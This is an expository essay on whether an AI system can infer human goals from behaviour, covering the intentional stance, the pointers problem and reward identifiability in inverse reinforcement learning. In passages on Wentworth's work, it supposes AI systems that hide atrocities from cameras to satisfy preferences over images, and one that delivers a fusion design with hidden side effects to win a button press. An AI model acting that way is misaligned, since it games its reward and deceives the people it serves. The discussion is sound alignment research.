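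*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent as a system that would change its policy if it knew that its decisions affected the world differently. For example, a driver who learns that the usual road is closed takes another road home. On the gene-level account, a man who learns that a sperm bank could give him dozens of children has an overwhelming reason to donate, but few men do. Records of what people do after learning something new could therefore distinguish the two accounts, while more records of ordinary commuting might not.

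### The intentional stance

Another participant in the 2018 exchange suggested calling Wentworth's problem "implementing the intentional stance", but thought the label was not quite right because the system should arrive at people's actual goals, not just at some goals that fit. "Intentional stance" is a term from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who had been writing about the idea since *Intentional Systems* (1971).

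Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three strategies for predicting a system's behaviour. From the *physical stance*, one works out what the system is made of and applies the laws of physics. From the *design stance*, one assumes that it works as designed, as most people do with an alarm clock. This fails if someone fills the clock with liquid helium. From the *intentional stance*, one treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its needs, and predicts that it will act accordingly. For Dennett, any system really does have beliefs and desires if this strategy reliably predicts much of its behaviour.

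One objection to Dennett's intentional stance is that anything could then count as having beliefs and desires. For example, we could predict that a lectern will stay put by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Dennett excludes the lectern because we already knew it would stay put and made up the desire to fit, so the stance adds no predictive power. The principle of least action fails as an account of a driver's desires for much the same reason.

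Dennett also imagines Martians who can predict people from physics alone, without the intentional stance. They can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. But countless other movements, by him or by someone else, would have had the same effect on the market. Dennett argues that if the Martians don't see this, they have missed a real pattern. Their model can predict one history completely without grouping together the different movements that would count as the same order for shares.

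A log contains only the movements that took place, so when it covers a single order, knowing about the alternatives doesn't make the Martians' model any more accurate. But if the log covers a million orders by thousands of brokers, a model with the concept of an order could encode it in far fewer bits than one that treats each order separately. Varied data therefore gives a learner a reason to find the human level of description, even if finer measurement of a single case doesn't.

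Dennett accepts that two rival interpretations of a person might predict about equally well, and thinks there may then be no further fact about which is right. But he regards this possibility as negligible in practice for human beings. A simple thermostat could just as well control the water level in a tank, so only its wiring connects its "beliefs" to temperature. As an engineer adds an eye, an ear, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy fuel, the device would work in fewer and fewer other settings. A person has so many connections of this sort that, Dennett thinks, only one interpretation remains practicable. This seems plausible for broad differences, such as whether someone wants to drive home or to crash. It is less convincing for close rivals, such as a dislike of driving fast near schools and a fear of hitting a child.

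### A pattern bought with some error

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, puts the argument in terms of data compression. A computer prints frames of 900 dots. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white, forming five black bars, and the computer adds random noise, more to some frames than to others. Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. Sending "bars, with the following exceptions" takes fewer if there are few exceptions. By the standard formula from information theory, describing the exceptions takes about 73 bits if 1% of the dots are wrong and about 730 if a quarter are. If half are wrong, there is no saving. On Dennett's criterion, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot copy, whether or not anyone has found it.

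More than one pattern can pass this test. Dennett imagines Jones, who bets on the next dot using a simple pattern and tolerates many errors, and Brown, who has found further structure in what Jones calls noise and is wrong only 5% of the time. Suppose Jones is wrong 30% of the time and Brown's pattern takes 1,000 more bits to describe. By the crossover calculation, Brown's total description, including the corrections for errors, becomes shorter than Jones's after about 1,700 dots. But Jones can reply that he is getting just as rich, because his predictions are quicker to work out and he can place more bets. At even odds, with stakes chosen to maximize long-run growth, Brown's money doubles about every 1.4 bets and Jones's about every 8.4. Jones does better if he can place more than six bets for each one Brown places.

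Brown has to repeat the calculation for every prediction, so more data won't remove the need for it. Wentworth considers only length and accuracy and assumes plenty of computing power. This leaves out the amount of calculation, which is why Dennett thinks it makes sense to describe people by their goals. From the intentional stance, it is easy to predict that someone will duck when a brick comes at them, but calculating this from photons and neurotransmitters is hopeless. That explains why people use the stance, but a machine with enough computing power would have less reason to.

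Dennett's other main example is the Game of Life, John Conway's grid of cells that are each on or off. A cell with exactly three neighbours on is on at the next step, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and any other cell is off. A large enough arrangement of cells can act as a general-purpose computer, and could therefore play chess against itself. William Poundstone estimated that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would take about ten trillion cells. An observer who knows the rule can predict every cell without error. Someone who recognises that the machine is playing chess can predict the next move in their head, though the prediction may fail if the program plays badly or stray debris breaks the machine.

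The physical model of this world is exact, and its rule can be written in three lines. A complete record of the cells would be better evidence for this model than for any chess-level account, yet the model has no terms for chess. Recovering the game requires an interpretation scheme that maps groups of cells onto pieces and moves. Finding the scheme wouldn't improve a learner's predictions, because the rule already predicts every cell. Even with the scheme, the arrangement contains two opposed goals, a win for White and a win for Black, and the rule gives no basis for choosing between them.

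Philosophers disagree about whether a closer look at the machinery would reveal the goals. In *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, Fodor and Lepore read Dennett as holding that, strictly speaking, there are no beliefs or desires, only a practically indispensable way of talking. Dennett calls his own view a mild realism. He describes Fodor as holding that the pattern in behaviour must also exist, with less noise, as structures in the brain, much as the program that printed the frames contains perfect bars. Dennett thinks that many small processes could add up to roughly orderly behaviour without a cleaner version of the pattern in the brain. Sufficiently detailed brain data might show the goal as a component of the physically accurate model if Fodor is right, but if Dennett is right, such data could keep improving the predictions without ever isolating a goal.

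Tyler Millhouse (2021) offers a criterion that depends less on what an observer finds useful. Under it, a physical system instantiates a pattern well if a short program can compute the interpretation that maps the system to the pattern. The Life machine would then be playing chess if a short program could compute the board position from the cells. Nobody knows how short a program for computing a person's goals from their atoms could be.

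### The pointers problem

People, too, have models that compress their data. *Real Patterns, the Predictive Mind, and the Cognitive Construction of the Manifest Image* argues that people learn these models by extracting real patterns from what they sense. Their goals concern the things in those models, such as homes and friends. In the 2020 post *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth asked what happens to such goals when a machine has a different and more accurate model.

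He represents a person as an ideal Bayesian agent whose world model is a causal network of variables X, and who picks the action a that maximises

E[u(X) | do(a)],

where "do" means that the agent sets the action instead of merely observing it. Most of the variables are *latent*, which means that the agent infers them and never observes them directly. Whether a smile is sincere is one example, and the position of each atom in a tree is another. The person cares about the true values of these variables and not just about their own estimates. Someone may want a friend who went missing ten years ago to be living happily, and never find out.

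One of his cases is an AI system that shows a person pictures from possible worlds, some with a genocide taking place, and asks for a ranking. The person ranks these worlds low if the pictures include news reports of mass graves, but otherwise doesn't notice the genocide. The system may conclude that people want mass killings kept out of the news. It would then have mistaken a value over what happens for a value over what the person sees.

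Some latent variables in a person's model may correspond to nothing in the world. If a person values the happiness of ghosts and there are no ghosts, an accurate model of the world has no variable for the system to improve. The system can adopt the person's model and make bad predictions, or it can keep its own, in which the inputs to the person's utility function may be undefined. Steinhardt had warned that a machine's wrong model can distort the values it infers. Wentworth thinks the problem is more fundamental, because it also includes flaws in the human's model, which designers cannot choose.

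Wentworth also says that the things he cares about are high-level, like trees and cars, so the difficulty isn't a shortage of low-level data. Some of these concepts would probably survive in a better model. "Tree" refers to a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, so an observer can learn something about one tree by examining another, and Wentworth expects that even an alien would notice the pattern. Pressure to predict well favors keeping such concepts, but it doesn't favor keeping a concept that people value if it predicts little.

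His setup is also ambiguous even when the agent is perfectly rational. Suppose someone's utility is their own comfort plus c times the happiness of a stranger whom none of their actions can affect. The second term adds the same amount to every option, so the person behaves identically whether c is 0 or 1,000. This means c can't be inferred from their behaviour, even though a machine that could affect the stranger would need its value.

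### Demski's clarifications and a critical review

Abram Demski, whose earlier posts gave the problem its name, endorsed Wentworth's description but objected to looking for a general correspondence between models and imposing it from outside. In his first comment, he argued that an AI helper should adopt the person's prior as well as their utility function. If an AI believes that the moon is made of blue cheese and the person doesn't trust this belief, its plans may be bad by the person's standards even if it has the right utility function. If the person does have good reason to trust the AI's model, an AI that started from the person's prior would come to trust it too, so starting from that prior loses nothing. Wentworth replied that this made him more inclined to see the problem as one of when a person would defer to the machine's model.

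Demski later distinguished the pointers problem from related problems that readers had confused with it, such as the fact that people lack the processing power to evaluate their own values fully, and that their behaviour doesn't determine those values. He located Wentworth's point mainly in the mismatch between the things people believe in and the things in the machine's model, and used depression as an example. Many psychologists think that depression is a set of symptoms that reinforce one another, with no single underlying variable. An AI that understood every link between the symptoms might have no variable called "depression", even though the people it served wanted depression cured. The AI should not merely convince people that it had cured their depression, but using their cruder model would discard some of what it knows.

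Demski proposes that the AI use models that, *according to human beliefs*, track the things people care about. For example, a patient can reasonably believe that an outstanding psychiatrist judges depression better than the patient does, without understanding the psychiatrist's theory. The proposal lets people endorse a more accurate model by their own standards rather than by predictive accuracy alone, though nobody has yet turned it into an algorithm.

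He also thought the ghost example was too easy as it stood. If ghosts don't exist, there is no need to please them. Even a person whose whole morality is based on pleasing ancestral ghosts poses no special difficulty if the AI can work out how they would revise their values after learning that the ghosts don't exist. The hard case is a person who doesn't trust how they would react and would want to think it over with more wisdom than they have.

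A reviewer commenting under Wentworth's essay called the question important but not very novel, citing Demski's work and De Blanc's "ontological crisis", in which a single agent replaces its own model of the world and has to redefine its goal in terms of the new one. The reviewer's main criticism was that Wentworth gives the person a fixed world model. Because people learn, the reviewer preferred to treat the model as a prior over many possible worlds, with a utility defined in each. The conflict between a true model and a human one then looks less severe, because the true model can be among the possibilities. But this raises the question of how an AI that uses the person's prior can do better than the person, if the person already acts nearly optimally by that prior. The reviewer answers that the AI can observe and act through other channels, one of which might be a programmable computer.

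### Extracting preferences from a physical world

Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, tries to find goals in physics without assuming that agents exist. The ethical theory of preference utilitarianism judges outcomes by how well they satisfy preferences, and he wants a definition of preference that applies to a purely physical world. He models the physical world as a cellular system like the Game of Life, with a set of cells, a finite set of states for each cell and a rule that maps each state of the world to the next. A *structure* is any finite group of cells together with their states. A utility function u assigns a number to each complete history of the world.

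He then asks how probable it is that a structure str, present at time i, has the goal u:

P(u|str@i) = P(str@i|u) · P(u) / P(str@i).

The prior P(u) is a simplicity prior over utility functions. The likelihood P(str@i|u) is the probability that an approximately rational agent who wanted to maximise u would have chosen to put this structure in that place at that time. The agent need not exist. Oesterheld treats a structure as having a goal if an agent with that goal would have chosen to put the structure there.

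The likelihood penalises unwanted goals that almost any structure would serve. Entropy increases around almost any structure, so a chooser who wanted more entropy could pick almost any of them, and each would have a small probability. Suppose a space of ten cells has 1,024 possible structures, of which 1,000 serve entropy and four serve a more specific goal, and the chooser picks at random among those that serve its goal. A structure that serves both has a likelihood of 1/1,000 under the entropy goal and 1/4 under the specific one, which favours the specific goal by about eight bits. The likelihood under a goal of least action is even lower, at 1/1,024, because all 1,024 structures obey the laws of this world. It is the same as for a chooser who doesn't care what happens.

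Gene copying is harder to rule out under the formula. A human liver is extremely unlikely as a random arrangement of atoms, but much more likely if it was chosen by something that wanted the body's genes copied. A desire for friendship explains few of the liver's details. A physical record of the whole body might therefore favour the gene-level goal over the person's own, and a more detailed record might favour it more strongly. Oesterheld equates a thing's goal with the purpose of whatever would have chosen it, which comes close to asking what natural selection was "for".

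Very simple structures are also a problem for the formula. An indifferent chooser would produce a block of 1,000 "on" cells with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, but a chooser who wanted those cells on would almost certainly produce it, and that goal takes few bits to state. The formula therefore seems to give the block a strong preference for being a block. Oesterheld intends the formula to treat meaningless structures as indifferent, but he concedes that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate comparisons between histories.

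He needs no boundary between agent and environment because he uses every possible boundary. The value of a history h is

Σᵢ Σ_{str@i} Σ_u P(u|str@i) · u(h),

summed over all times, all structures and all utility functions. The driver counts as a structure, and so do the driver's left hand and the driver together with half the dashboard. For someone who wants to know what *this driver* wants, the sum leaves the choice of structure still to be made. Oesterheld also notes that his formula is incomputable, that a real application would require complete information at the level of particles, and that the likelihood requires an agreed theory of rational choice, which doesn't exist. The sum may diverge or depend on the order of its terms.

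### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) make the opposite assumption, that someone has already identified a system, which takes inputs x and returns outputs y at each time step. They then ask whether a goal fits the system's behaviour better than a mechanical rule does, and present this comparison as a formal version of Dennett's intentional and physical stances.

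A *device* is any rule that maps the history so far to probabilities for the next output. An *agent* has a utility function and usually takes one of the best actions for it, with a probability ε of doing something else. The method averages the predictions of all devices, weighted by their priors, into a mixture M_d, and those of all agents into a mixture M_g. With even prior odds,

P(agent|x,y) = M_g(y|x) / [M_d(y|x) + M_g(y|x)].

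Saying that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, so Newton's laws describe it better. A thermostat is about equally simple to describe as a device or as something with a goal. AlphaGo's policy network, which plays Go well even without searching ahead, takes a long list of apparently arbitrary weights to describe as a device, but only a few words to describe by its goal: "it wants to win at Go."

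The test took place in a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The experimenter moved a triangle around the grid, and the method compared four goals, one for each balloon, with devices that react only to the cell in front and the last move. The table gives each account's loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the whole path.

| Path | Device loss | Agent loss | Favoured account |
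|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | agent |
| Changing target midway, agent may switch goals | 64.5 | 30.3 | agent |
| The same path, agent keeps one goal | 64.5 | 92.1 | device |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | device, at 92% |

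The path straight to the magenta balloon favours the agent account by about 940 to 1. The classification of the path with a change of target depends heavily on the assumed planner. If the planner doesn't allow agents to switch goals, the method classes purposeful movement as a mechanical reaction. It also classes a triangle that turns whenever it meets a wall as a device, although a person might say that the triangle wants to avoid walls. Avoiding walls was not one of the four available goals.

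In these tests, the evidence for an agent can keep growing because the devices are limited. In the general version, the devices include every computable rule, with a simplicity prior over the programs. One such program is an interpreter that takes a utility function and works out what an agent with it would do. As Orseau and colleagues note, describing an agent as a device therefore adds at most the length of the interpreter to the description. If that length is 500 bits, the evidence for an agent can never exceed 500 bits, even over an infinitely long path. The two accounts eventually make the same predictions, and the accuracy gain falls to zero.

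A prior that also penalises slow programs weakens this equivalence, but it counts the time devices spend on planning and not the time agents do, so everything may start to look like an agent. To compensate, Orseau and colleagues suggest doubling the penalty on the length of the utility function. That may be sensible, but it is the analyst's decision, and no path the triangle takes could show whether it is right. They accept that the probability of agency is subjective and depends on the observer's background knowledge.

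They also rely heavily on an assumption about boundaries. The experimenter decides that the triangle is the system and the walls are its environment. In a recording of a street, someone would first have to decide whether the system is the driver, the car with the driver in it or the whole queue of traffic. Wentworth's model of a person likewise assumes a clean boundary between agent and world, to keep the pointers problem separate from the problem of where to draw that boundary.

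### Letting the programmer choose the level

Qiaochu's reply to Wentworth, that the programmer has already chosen the level of description, is strongest when applied to the reward's domain, the set of things the reward can depend on. If the reward can depend only on the car's position and speed and the colour of the light, the method cannot express a reward about atoms, however much data it gets. For a narrow task, this keeps the hypotheses at roughly the level the programmer had in mind, though the inferred reward can still treat the effects of a driver's reaction time as part of the driver's goal.

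The reply also assumes that all the interesting variation in the data comes from the driver's choices. In a car with automatic emergency braking, the system makes some of the hardest stops, and a learner that attributes them to the driver may infer that the driver prefers to stop at the last moment. A satnav may also have chosen the route. A programmer can deal with such cases one at a time if the task is narrow enough to list them.

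Critics in the exchange said that this doesn't carry over to a person's long-term values, and the pointers problem helps to explain why. The programmer has to choose a domain for the reward. If it is video frames, the system learns which frames people prefer, and can satisfy those preferences with a world in which graves are hidden from the camera. If it is the complete physical state, the hypotheses again include rewards defined over atoms. The programmer could instead list human concepts such as friendship and health, but would then have to specify what those concepts refer to in a world that the machine models in other terms. A fixed list would also go out of date. As Wentworth notes, even the idea of genetic engineering might not have fitted a premodern thinker's world model.

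One critic concluded that learning long-term values by IRL already looked doomed, and another participant thought that such learning was possible but not by the traditional methods. A commenter under *The Pointers Problem* was more hopeful about the choice of domain, arguing that a very capable AI system will understand what people mean by English words, so people can identify the right variables for it in sentences. Someone else doubted this, because the machine's concept of a fusion generator might leave out safety features that people take for granted. Wentworth objected that understanding isn't enough. If an AI's training rewards it whenever a person presses a button, and the person promises to press it in return for a fusion generator design, the AI may know exactly what the person means and still deliver a design whose side effects they won't notice until after they have pressed the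 button. The commenter agreed, but regarded this as a separate problem of motivation, which arises only once the machine has found the right variables.

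## Proofs when the decision rule is known

A programmer who has settled the level of description may still be unable to tell which reward a driver has. Suppose the programmer also knows the driver's planner, and the log is long enough to reveal the whole policy exactly. These are the most favourable conditions IRL can have, and under them it is possible to prove which rewards still fit the policy.

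### A driver who makes no mistakes

Ng and Russell's paper of 2000, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, starts with a perfectly rational planner and finds every reward function for which a given policy is optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the condition for a reward that depends only on the state:

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

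R lists one reward per state, P_π contains the transition probabilities under the driver's policy, P_a contains those under action a, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R equals V, the total discounted reward from each state, because V = R + γP_πV. The condition therefore requires that no other action leads, on average, to states with a higher V.

Suppose a road has a slow lane and a fast lane, and at each moment a driver can stay or switch. This driver always stays in the slow lane and leaves the fast one. If the slow lane gives reward R₁ and the fast lane gives R₂, then V₁ − V₂ = R₁ − R₂, and the condition reduces to R₁ ≥ R₂. The policy shows that the driver doesn't prefer the fast lane, but it doesn't show how much the driver prefers the slow one, if at all. A reward of zero for both lanes also satisfies the condition, as any constant reward does when the driver is assumed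 to be perfectly rational.

Ng and Russell dealt with this by choosing, from the rewards consistent with the driver's behavior, the one that maximizes a score. The score is the margin by which the driver's action beats the next best one, summed over all states, minus a penalty μΣ|R(s)| on the size of the rewards. The Gradient explains that the penalty pushes most entries to zero, and that a stronger penalty produces a simpler reward. This early way of favoring simple rewards is equivalent to using a Laplacian prior, one of the crude priors in Bayesian methods.

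On the two-lane road, the margins add up to 2(R₁ − R₂). If the programmer limits rewards to the range from −1 to 1, any μ below 2 selects (1, −1), and any μ above 2 selects (0, 0). A strong enough preference for simplicity therefore selects a reward that doesn't explain the policy at all. The programmer can't use the log to set μ, because all the candidates fit the policy.

A perfectly rational driver's choices also don't reveal how much the driver cares about each outcome. A driver who never runs a red light might lose 10 units of reward by running one, or 1,000. An assistant would need to know which before deciding whether to run a red light on the way to a hospital.

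### Potential shaping

Some changes to a reward make no difference to behaviour in any environment. Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell described the main family of them in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential, and add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along any endless path the additions cancel in pairs. The term γΦ(s₁) from the first step cancels the −γΦ(s₁) that the second step contributes after discounting, and so on, until only −Φ(s₀) remains. All paths from the same starting state gain or lose the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change.

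For example, suppose the office has a potential of 0, a bridge 5 and home 10, with γ at 0.9. Driving from the office to the bridge then earns an extra 4.5, driving from the bridge to home earns an extra 4, and each time step at home earns an extra −1. The discounted total is 4.5 + 3.6 − 8.1 = 0, the same as for staying at the office forever. Adding these extra rewards doesn't change the driver's behaviour, though someone who read the new reward might conclude that the driver enjoys travelling and mildly dislikes being home.

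The 1999 paper also proves a converse, that any change to the reward other than shaping or multiplication by a positive constant may alter the best policy in some environment. More changes preserve the optimal policies in a single, known environment, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all of them for a given task. For example, raising the penalty for running red lights from 10 to 1,000 isn't shaping, but it doesn't change the policy on any road where the driver already stops.

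### One free number for every state

A driver who sometimes makes mistakes reveals more, because how often they make a mistake depends on how much reward it loses them. Cao and colleagues study an agent that maximises the discounted sum of its rewards plus λ times the entropy of its choices, where entropy measures how random the choices are. This is the model behind maximum-entropy IRL. It closely resembles the noisy rationality described earlier, with λ in place of 1/α, except that this agent allows for its own future randomness when it works out what an action is worth.

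Three equations define the agent:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)]

V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ)

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ)

The sum runs over the available actions, and logarithms in this model are natural ones. Taking the logarithm of the last equation gives λ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Substituting the first equation for Q and rearranging gives

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

The observer knows the policy, λ, γ and the transition probabilities, so only V is unknown. Cao and colleagues prove that the policy does not constrain V. For any function V, the formula produces a reward that leads to the observed policy and has V as its value function.

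The proof must show that an agent with the constructed reward would assign the value V(s) to each state s. Let g(s) be the difference between the agent's value and the chosen V(s), divided by λ. From the definitions, exp(g(s)) is an average of terms of the form exp(γ × the mean of g over the next states). The largest difference therefore can't exceed γ times itself, so it can't be positive, because γ is below 1. By the same argument, the smallest difference can't be negative, so every difference is zero.

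Counting gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers. The policy supplies n(k − 1), since the probabilities in each state must add up to one. That leaves n free numbers, one for each state. One of them only raises or lowers all rewards together, which is harmless, but the other n − 1 can matter. In a world of a million states, a complete and exact record of the policy leaves those 999,999 numbers undetermined. Similar algebra gives n free numbers for the original form of noisy rationality, in which the agent expects to act perfectly from the next step on.

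Now let the driver on the two-lane road be noisy, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9. The driver stays in the slow lane with probability 0.8 and in the fast lane with probability 0.5. Two choices of V give these rewards:

| Lane and action | Probability | Reward if V = (0, 0) | Reward if V = (0, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow lane, stay | 0.8 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Slow lane, switch | 0.2 | −1.61 | −10.61 |
| Fast lane, stay | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.31 |
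| Fast lane, switch | 0.5 | −0.69 | 9.31 |

The second reward is the first plus a refundable deposit. The driver pays 9 to enter the fast lane, earns 1 in interest for each step there, and gets 10 back on leaving. The refund comes at least one step later, so after discounting, the interest and refund together are worth exactly the 9 paid. The driver therefore has no reason to change lanes more or less often than under the first reward.

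Suppose roadworks now put up a barrier, so that trying to switch out of the fast lane leaves the car where it is. Under the first reward, staying and trying to switch are worth the same there, and the driver chooses each half the time. Under the second, trying to switch is still worth 9 more than staying, so the driver steers toward the barrier 99.99% of the time. An observer can't tell from the original log, however long it is, which of these will happen.

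The value lost depends on which reward is true. If the second is true, an assistant that has learned the first chooses at random beside the barrier and collects about 4.8 per step, while the best policy collects 9.3. With γ at 0.9, the *regret*, the value lost by following the wrong policy, is 45. If the first is true and the assistant has learned the second, there is no regret beside the barrier, since both actions yield the same reward there.

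The example assumes that the refund rewards the attempt to switch. If it instead rewards leaving the lane, the driver beside the barrier gets only the interest whichever action they choose, so they are indifferent again. That version is ordinary potential shaping, which is harmless in every environment. On the original road an attempt to switch always succeeded, so the log contains no evidence about which version is right. Because two rewards that agree under one set of transitions can disagree under another, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) lets the reward depend on the next state as well as on the current state and action.

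Cao and colleagues' result also applies to the unwanted goals that worried Wentworth. If the recorded state includes the driver's molecules, V can depend on the number of copies of a gene in the driver's cells. The resulting reward adds a term for extra copies, subtracts one for them later, and predicts the same driving as the reward without these terms. Its accuracy gain is therefore zero, and only the prior can favor or disfavor it.

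Choosing V = (0, 0), or any other constant V, means assuming that the driver ignores the future. The rewards in that column are the logarithms of the probabilities. Cao and colleagues think that many maximum-entropy IRL methods implicitly make this assumption, because they treat the probability of an action as proportional to the exponential of its immediate reward. Their criticism doesn't apply to the causal version of the method that Skalse and Abate describe, in which the agent considers the future.

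### Watching the same goal in other settings

The ambiguity comes from mixing immediate rewards with future ones, so an observer can reduce it by also watching an agent that weighs the future differently. Cao and colleagues consider two agents with the same reward but different discount factors or transition probabilities. Each agent's policy gives an equation for the reward r in terms of that agent's value function V. Subtracting one equation from the other removes r and leaves linear equations in the two value functions, one for each state-action pair. If the actions' effects vary enough, these equations either determine the reward up to a constant or show that no single reward fits both agents.

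On the two-lane road, observing a second driver with a discount factor of 0.5 would show which of the two rewards is correct. Under the first reward, this driver would behave like the first driver, with an 80% chance of staying in the slow lane when already there and a 50% chance of staying in the fast lane. Under the second reward, the refund comes too late to make up for the deposit, so those chances would be 99.6% and 1.4%.

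Watching the original driver beside the barrier would also work, because the odds in favour of trying to switch there are exp(0.9(V₂ − V₁)). If the driver tries 71% of the time, V₂ − V₁ is about 1.

Even when a reward can be identified in principle, doing so can require a great deal of data. Cao and colleagues point out that the equations may be badly conditioned, meaning that small errors in the estimated policies cause large errors in the reward. Suppose the true V is (0, 1). A second driver with a discount factor of 0.5 would stay in the fast lane 38.6% of the time, and about 80 visits would be enough to distinguish this from 50%. A second driver with a discount factor of 0.89 would stay 49.7% of the time, and distinguishing this from 50% would take more than 80,000 visits.

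Amin and Singh let the observer design the environments. They distinguish two kinds of ambiguity about the reward. *Representational* ambiguity, which they regard as superficial, concerns only the units and the zero point. For example, the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, ⅓, ⅔, 1) lead a perfectly rational agent to the same behaviour in every possible environment. *Experimental* ambiguity arises because the environments observed so far don't distinguish between rewards that would lead to different behaviour elsewhere.

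In one of their examples, an agent in a grid always takes the shortest path to a square x. Another square, y, may also be worth something to it. The observer can move the walls until x is 11 steps away and y only 4. If the agent now goes to y and stays there, y must be worth at least γ⁷ times as much as x, or 48% as much when γ is 0.9.

If the observer can choose any transitions, a short series of experiments is enough to estimate the reward. The observer first offers the agent pairs of states and records which it prefers, halving the candidates for the best state each time, and then does the same for the worst. Next, in every other state, the observer offers a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads to the best or worst state. Adjusting the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent gives each state's reward on a scale from 0 to 1. The number of experiments grows as log(d/ε)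 for d states and a precision of ε. For 1,000 states and a precision of 1%, about 27 are enough, although each must reveal the agent's choices in every state.

Even this procedure cannot rule out the all-zero reward, so Amin and Singh only require a method to succeed when the agent has some preference.

They consider this much freedom to arrange the world unrealistic, so they give a second method for an observer with a limited set of environments. At each step, the observer chooses the environment that is guaranteed to eliminate the largest volume of possible rewards. They prove that this needs only a logarithmic factor more experiments than the best possible strategy. In their simulations, the agent moved around a 10 × 10 grid with one square worth 10, five worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. They first used Ng and Russell's selection rule to infer the rewards from one maze at a time, trying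 combinations of 100 random mazes and ten penalty strengths. Even the best combination gave an estimate that was off by more than 5 for at least one square.

The gambles would be hard to arrange with people, because the best and worst states of a person's life can't be offered as prizes. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) studied a less intrusive arrangement, in which a machine acts for a person in a sequence of tasks and the person demonstrates the right behaviour whenever the machine's choice surprises them. The aim is to keep surprises few, so the machine need not learn any part of the reward that never affects a task. Paul Rolland and colleagues (2022) gave a necessary and sufficient rank condition for identifying a reward from several experts. They also gave conditions under which the experts' data allow a machine to act well in a new environment even if the reward remains ambiguous.

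All the results that combine agents or settings assume that the reward is the same across them, but two drivers with different discount factors probably also like different things. If the equations have no solution, the observer learns that the assumption is false. If they have a solution by coincidence, the observer would infer a precise but wrong reward. Cao and colleagues' result also requires the observer to know λ, because doubling both the reward and λ leaves every choice probability unchanged in every environment.

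### Fixing the reward by convention

Economists meet the same ambiguity when they estimate *dynamic discrete choice* models. In these models, people choose repeatedly among a few options, and each choice depends partly on random influences that the economist can't see. Under a common assumption about those influences, the choice probabilities have the same exponential form as the noisy driver's. Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar showed in 2002 that an economist has to fix in advance the distribution of the unseen influences, the discount factor, and the payoff of one reference action in every state. The data then determine the other payoffs.

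It is easy to see why a reference action is enough. If r(s,a₀) = 0 in every state for some action a₀, the formula for r becomes

V(s) = γE[V(s′)|s,a₀] − λ log π(a₀|s),

which has exactly one solution for V. For the driver, suppose that staying is the reference action. Then V is (2.23, 6.93), and switching is worth −5.62 in the slow lane and 4.23 in the fast lane. If switching is the reference action instead, V is (11.75, 11.27), and staying is worth 0.95 in the slow lane and 0.43 in the fast lane.

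Both conventions reproduce the policy exactly, but they give different predictions beside the barrier. Under the first, the driver will try to switch 98.6% of the time, and under the second, 39%. Such a convention is safe for questions whose answers don't depend on it, such as what the driver will do on the same road tomorrow. For other questions, it needs a justification, such as evidence that staying in lane carries no penalty for the driver.

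Other restrictions can conflict with the data. Suppose the reward depends only on the lane, not on the action. The odds of ending up in the slow lane rather than the fast one should then be the same wherever the driver starts, because the two destinations are the same. For the driver in the example, they are 4 to 1 from the slow lane and 1 to 1 from the fast lane, so no reward of this kind fits. If the driver had left the fast lane 80% of the time, one would fit. The slow lane would be worth 1.54 more per step than the fast lane, and the reward would be determined up to an additive constant.

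Cao and colleagues give the exact conditions under which such a restriction identifies the reward. It fails to do so, for example, when a driver's trips alternate between morning and evening whatever the driver does. An observer can then add 9 to the reward for every morning and subtract 10 from the reward for every evening. With γ at 0.9 the changes cancel, so the observer can't tell from the driver's choices whether they prefer mornings.

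A deadline can also help identify the reward if the reward doesn't change over time and the observer knows what the final state is worth. If the final state is worth nothing, for example, the noisy driver's last choice depends only on immediate rewards. The driver would then stay in the fast lane half the time under the first reward in the table and about once in 8,000 times under the second. Cao and colleagues extend earlier work by Kim and colleagues to show that policies observed over a known finite period identify the reward up to a constant if the actions' effects vary enough.

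Dvijotham and Todorov, in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs* (2010), restrict the decision problem to a class in which the policy uniquely determines both the cost function and the value function. The class includes the grid worlds common in reinforcement learning. Before applying the result to a person, an observer would need evidence that the person's problem belongs to this class, since a policy alone can't show that the person's costs have the required form.

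### Transfer and slightly wrong models

Skalse and Abate put these results into a common framework. They treat a behavioural model as a function f from rewards to policies. Two rewards belong to the same group if f maps them to the same policy. An observer with unlimited data can identify the group but not which reward in it is the true one. This ambiguity is harmless if all rewards in the same group give the same answer for whatever the observer wants to compute.

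They apply the framework to the three standard planners, which are perfectly rational, noisily rational and entropy-maximising. For all three, the ambiguity is harmless if the learned reward is used in the environment where the observer learned it, but the reward may not work in a new environment. This limits the advantage that Ng and Russell claimed for learning a reward instead of a policy, because a reward can transfer better only if the observer has picked a suitable one from the group.

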